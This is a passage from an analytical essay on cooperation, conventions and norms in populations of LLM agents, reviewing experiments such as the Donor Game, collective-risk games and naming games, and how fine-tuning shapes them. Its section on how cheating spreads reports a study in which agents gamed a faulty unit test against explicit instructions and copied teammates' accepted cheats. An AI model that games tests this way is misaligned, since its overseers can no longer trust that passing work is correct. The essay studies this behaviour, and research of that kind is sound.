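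| Experience | No change if the history is the same | Play follows what others did and whether it met with approval | Play changes, even if copying others earns nothing |

A single experimental change rarely shows why an agent behaves as it does. An agent that stops giving when its partners do could be recalling tit for tat, calculating that giving no longer benefits it, or imitating them. An experimenter can distinguish calculation from imitation by letting the agent see other players' conduct while making that conduct irrelevant to its payoff. A calculating agent would ignore what the others do, but an imitating agent would still copy it.

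### Do models recognise the game?

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) disguised a single round of the prisoner's dilemma as a story. A language model wrote 100 stories for each combination of a subject (such as sport or modern diplomacy), a real or imaginary setting, and a relationship between the two parties. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then chose an action in each story and justified it.

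The models often recognised the disguised game. Depending on the model, 16.5 to 70.5 per cent of the justifications mentioned the prisoner's dilemma or game theory. Cooperation differed only slightly when a model mentioned them, but it varied greatly with the context. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 per cent of the time and with enemies 44 per cent. Llama cooperated in 75 per cent of stories about present-day world politics and 26 per cent of stories about sport. If models only repeated what they had read about the prisoner's dilemma, recognising it should have made their choices more uniform. However, a model can recognise a game without mentioning it, so the comparison may understate the effect of recognition.

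Some of the variation probably comes from faulty stories. In one printed example, the emperor Theodosius II and the king of Persia each choose between building an army and investing in the economy. Both get moderate growth whether they both arm or both invest, so mutual restraint gains them nothing and the story isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

The results are also a reason to doubt that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was simply kinder than GPT-4o. Averaged over all the stories, GPT-4o cooperated 59 per cent of the time and Claude about 55 per cent, although Claude's populations were far more generous in the Donor Game.

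Framing affects some models much more than others. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had models play a bluffing game under different descriptions. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59 per cent of the time whatever the description, while GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 8 per cent to at least 65. The paper's first version reported the opposite because of a bug in the analysis. The software had also replaced some models' empty answers with fixed moves, which made Kimi K2 appear to have a style of play it didn't have. An apparent disposition may therefore come from the code used to run the experiment or analyse its results.

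### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) treats recognition as a defect in an experiment. It audits 576 simulated societies from 350 papers against six requirements, whose initials form the name:

- Profile: the agents have different backgrounds.
- Interaction: they respond to one another, rather than to statistics that the researcher supplies.
- Memory: they keep and update what they have learned.
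- Minimal control: the prompt doesn't steer them towards the expected result.
- Unawareness: they can't tell what the experiment is about.
- Realism: the researcher compares the results with data on real people, and not just with a theoretical model.

To check unawareness, the audit gave six current models the instructions from each study and asked them to infer the study's purpose. They were right in 65.2 per cent of cases. A study failed if at least half of the models were right. Only 29 per cent of the studies on cooperation, reciprocity and trust passed, as did about 11 per cent of those on public goods and shared resources. Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six requirements. In an earlier pilot, older models recognised the purpose in 50.8 per cent of cases, but the pilot covered just 39 papers, so newer models may not be the only reason for the increase.

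The generational Donor Game would probably fail at least two of these standards, because its agents have no individual backgrounds and a model could easily recognise the game from the prompt.

The audit's best evidence that recognition matters comes from a simulation of friendship. According to balance theory in sociology, a group of three is stable if, for example, all three are friends or two friends share an enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 61 per cent of groups became balanced, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. In a redesigned version, agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, and the figure fell to 34 per cent. But the redesign also gave agents varied personalities and less exact information, so recognition may account for only part of the drop.

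A model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it unprompted, and Robinson and Burden found that it may act much the same whether or not it does. The audit is also aimed at claims about human society, whereas Vallinder and Hughes study how AI agents behave, so a model's familiarity with game theory is part of what they are studying. Recognition still limits how far their findings extend to deployed agents, because the requests for help these agents receive rarely look like a Donor Game.

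### Contributions that benefit nobody

Huynh and colleagues found one of the clearest signs of a disposition by removing every reason to cooperate. In their collective-risk game, six copies of a model start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with a stated probability. When that probability is zero, an agent that contributes loses units and helps nobody. The table shows how much the average agent contributed at zero risk.

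| Prompt | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 37.4 |
| Neutral wording | 0.4 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 39.8 |
| Neutral wording, and only the agent's own payoff matters | 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models contributed anyway, and three of those gave roughly 20 units, an equal share of the target. Removing words such as "disaster" made little difference. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered nearly eliminated contributions from Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced Qwen's.

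Under the original prompt, all the models except Grok contributed about as much at low risk as at high risk, provided the risk was above zero. On average, though, a group gains from reaching the target only if the risk is above one half. A very cautious player might also contribute at low risk, but Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when asked separately which course paid better, and their answers made no difference to their contributions, which reasoning from the rules can't easily explain.

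The title of Huynh and colleagues' paper, *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, is slightly overstated, because the models did adapt to their partners. When the models played with five scripted partners who gave nothing, a fair share or the maximum, partner type explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent.

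The cause of the default is still unclear. It may be a trained habit of doing one's share, or it may be arithmetic, since a target of 120 split among six players over ten rounds gives an obvious answer of 2 units each per round. The Donor Game has no target to divide and does state a selfish goal, so a default of this kind would probably have less influence there.

### What fine-tuning changes

Researchers often suspect fine-tuning when models are unusually generous. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. People usually offer 40 to 50 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B offered 68 per cent on average, and Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human ratings had made it too polite. This is a conjecture, because they didn't compare any model before and after fine-tuning.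 A fine-tuned model's generosity could also depend on whom it was acting for. By one of their estimates, Llama 3.3 70B offered 92 per cent when it played for itself against another AI and 20 per cent when it advised a person.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of small open models from seven families: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; a version trained on example answers; and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. One of the games was a three-player donation game in which each player could help both of the others at once.

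When they could see up to 40 past rounds, base models helped in about 54 per cent of decisions. The rate fell to about 14 per cent after training on example answers and 10 per cent after the final stage. Fine-tuning made these models much less cooperative, whereas the helpfulness explanation predicts that it would make them more cooperative.

The base models' 54 per cent may not reflect generosity, though. It stayed the same whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times, and a model choosing blindly between two options would produce a similar figure. Base models did respond somewhat to the cost in another game, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. They volunteered 81 per cent of the time when the cost was low and 70 per cent when it was high, compared with 46 and 34 per cent for the fully trained versions.

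The prompts also instructed players to aim for a high long-run payoff. Fine-tuning teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that follows this instruction more closely may well help other players less. Developers train models to be helpful mainly to the user, who in these games is the person asking for a high score.

Fine-tuning also changed how models responded to a longer history of play. When Liu and colleagues extended the visible record from two rounds to 40, average cooperation across six games fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models trained on example answers and 11 points in models that had completed the final training stage.

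Measurements inside one model also support this. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks which answer Llama-3-8B favours at successive layers during a prisoner's dilemma. The base version leans almost entirely towards cooperation by the later layers and stays there, while the fine-tuned version moves back towards defection in the last layer. At least in this model, the cooperative leaning came from the original training text, and fine-tuning counteracted it.

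Other changes to a finished model can also affect how it plays. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open models play a prisoner's dilemma on a grid of 625 agents, using rules from an earlier experiment on people. Cooperation levels differed markedly between models. Two Llama models also had different cooperation levels from versions of them that third parties had edited to stop refusing requests.

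Liu and colleagues compared only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't released base versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on the models from the Donor Game.

### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Learning in a population is easiest to see when the behaviour is arbitrary, because then neither kindness nor calculation favours one option. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a naming game played by groups of 24 agents. Two agents at a time each pick one of ten names, and both gain 100 points if they match or lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and doesn't know that it belongs to a population. The groups still settled on a shared name, which varied between runs.

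Some names won more often than others even though single agents had no preference between them. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose half the agents use name A and half use B. When two agents disagree, the one using A switches with probability 0.45 and the one using B switches with probability 0.55. A gains a user if only the B user switches, which has probability 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.3025. B gains one with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.2025. With r = 0.2025/0.3025, or about 0.67, the chance that B eventually takes over a population of N agents is

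r^(N/2) / (1 + r^(N/2)).

| Population | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 24 | 0.8% |
| 100 | practically 0 |

No agent in the example prefers A at the start. The bias lies in how agents react to disagreement, so testing them one at a time with an empty memory would miss it. In a small group, chance can still overcome the bias, but a large group almost always settles on A.

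Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models with 11 pairs of words and found that interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse it. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold varied from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. For the larger populations, they used simple simulated agents that chose words with probabilities measured once from each model, so those results depend on how well the probabilities represent the model.

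Donor Game populations have only 12 agents, so chance can have a large effect on the outcome of a run. This may partly explain why some Claude runs succeeded and others failed. Much larger Claude populations might nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, but no published experiment has varied the population size in that game.

### Norms adopted by vote

A norm of cooperation is harder to sustain than a shared name, because individuals can gain by breaking it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents shared a fishery without being told how their actions determined their payoffs. In each round they decided how hard to fish and whether to punish another agent at their own expense. They also saw how other agents had fared, and proposed and voted on rules for the group. A run ended after 50 rounds, or sooner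 if the fish ran out or an agent starved.

The researchers then removed parts of this design for three models. Groups with neither votes nor information about others lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups with only the information lasted 18, and groups with only votes lasted 27. Voting was especially useful to groups whose members started with selfish views. These groups lasted 38 rounds when they could vote but not imitate. The rule a group adopted evidently changed its members' behavior, as a learned norm should.

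The benefit of voting depended on the model. With votes alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds and groups using the other two models lasted 32. In the main experiment, with seven models and a fast-growing fish stock, the choice of model explained 28 per cent of the variation in survival, while the mix of altruistic and selfish starting views explained only 2 per cent. Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because agents also starved when they fished too little.

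### How cheating spreads

Other agents can also undo a disposition. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code just to pass it. GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

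A teammate's cheat in the record provides a working method and suggests that cheating is allowed, and both seem to matter. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, but most agents still cheated. Permission also had an effect without an example. When single agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

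The habit of cheating persisted within a conversation but not much beyond it. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. Among new agents that took over with only a predecessor's written notes, 39 per cent cheated. Newcomers to the Donor Game also inherit only written advice, so a population could easily lose a habit that no agent has written down.

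Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This resistance to copying may not extend to Claude models in general. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These experiments show how strongly peers can influence an agent whose parameters never change. A norm of giving might spread less readily, because copying a cheat solves the agent's own problem, whereas copying a generous donation means giving up some of its own resources.

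### Can games with stated payoffs reveal a model's norms?

Stavros Anagnou and Christoph Salge argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that experiments like the Donor Game can't show which norms models already have. The prompt defines success for the agents, and theory already predicts much of what agents pursuing that goal will do. In real work, goals are often vaguer. An agent buying supplies for a firm may be instructed to get a good deal while its training also inclines it to help the seller's agent. The norms that form among many such agents couldn't be predicted from a payoff table.

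Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm. Members of the population must come to behave more alike. The pattern must depend, or have once depended, on members being able to reward or punish one another. Similar populations must also be able to settle on different patterns.

The Claude populations meet some of these conditions. Horibe and Toyokawa found that Claude's strategies became more alike, and the original runs ended at very different levels of giving. But Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record of past donations without ever removing it, so nobody knows whether Claude's agents would stop giving if donors couldn't tell who had been generous. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs, so there is no sign that those populations could have settled on anything else.

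Populations of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o agents diverged even though they had the same payoffs and the same stated goal. The payoffs can't account for that difference, so it must have come from the models. This is the best reply to Anagnou and Salge's argument that outcomes in such games follow largely from the payoff structure. Explicit payoffs also make some dispositions easier to detect. Huynh and colleagues could identify contributions that benefited nobody only because the rules specified what every contribution was worth.

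This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A model that departs from the choice with the highest payoff may have miscalculated, and two models may differ in skill rather than in what they value. Anagnou and Salge's own proposal would help with this problem: give models matched tasks with and without stated payoffs, and compare base models with fine-tuned ones. The argument therefore counts against treating cooperation in a single game as evidence of a model's own norms, but the experiment they recommend would still include games with stated payoffs.

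They also accept the objection that fine-tuning is itself a social process, since people reward the answers they approve of, but point out that these rewards stop when training ends. A deployed model keeps the habit even though the agents around it have never enforced it. The habit could become the agents' own norm if they began to reward one another for following it and punish one another for breaking it.

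### How a prior limits what a population can learn

If training also determines how a model responds to other agents, a behaviour can be both learned and due to training. Suppose populations of one model give 60 per cent after inheriting generous advice and 20 per cent after inheriting stingy advice, while populations of another model give 10 per cent either way. The first model's populations learned their generosity, because a different history would have made them stingy. But the second model couldn't have learned it from the same advice. Because the generosity depends on both the history and the model, the 60 per cent can't sensibly be divided into a part due to each.

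Several experiments fit this description. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both saw accepted cheats by their teammates, but only GPT-5.6 Luna copied them. Voting on group rules helped GPT-4o much less than it helped two other models. In some naming games, a large population could have kept using the less favoured word if it had started with that word, but it never settled on that word from an even start.

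It helps to separate how a model plays with no history from how far different histories can change its play. Vallinder and Hughes's results partly answer both questions. Claude's first generations gave about half of their resources, and some later ones gave more while others gave less. GPT-4o's first generations gave little and later ones gave even less, which leaves open whether its populations couldn't sustain generosity or just never found a strategy that would.

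An experimenter could test whether GPT-4o can keep a norm that it doesn't develop unaided by giving a new GPT-4o population the tenth-generation strategies from a successful Claude run and letting it rewrite them as usual. If donations stayed high for another ten generations, GPT-4o would have kept the norm. If they fell, the norm would be out of its reach under those conditions. By Anagnou and Salge's third test, an outcome that a population never reaches from its normal starting point doesn't count as an alternative. Such an outcome would still matter to anyone who writes the first instructions for a group of agents, because they choose the starting point.
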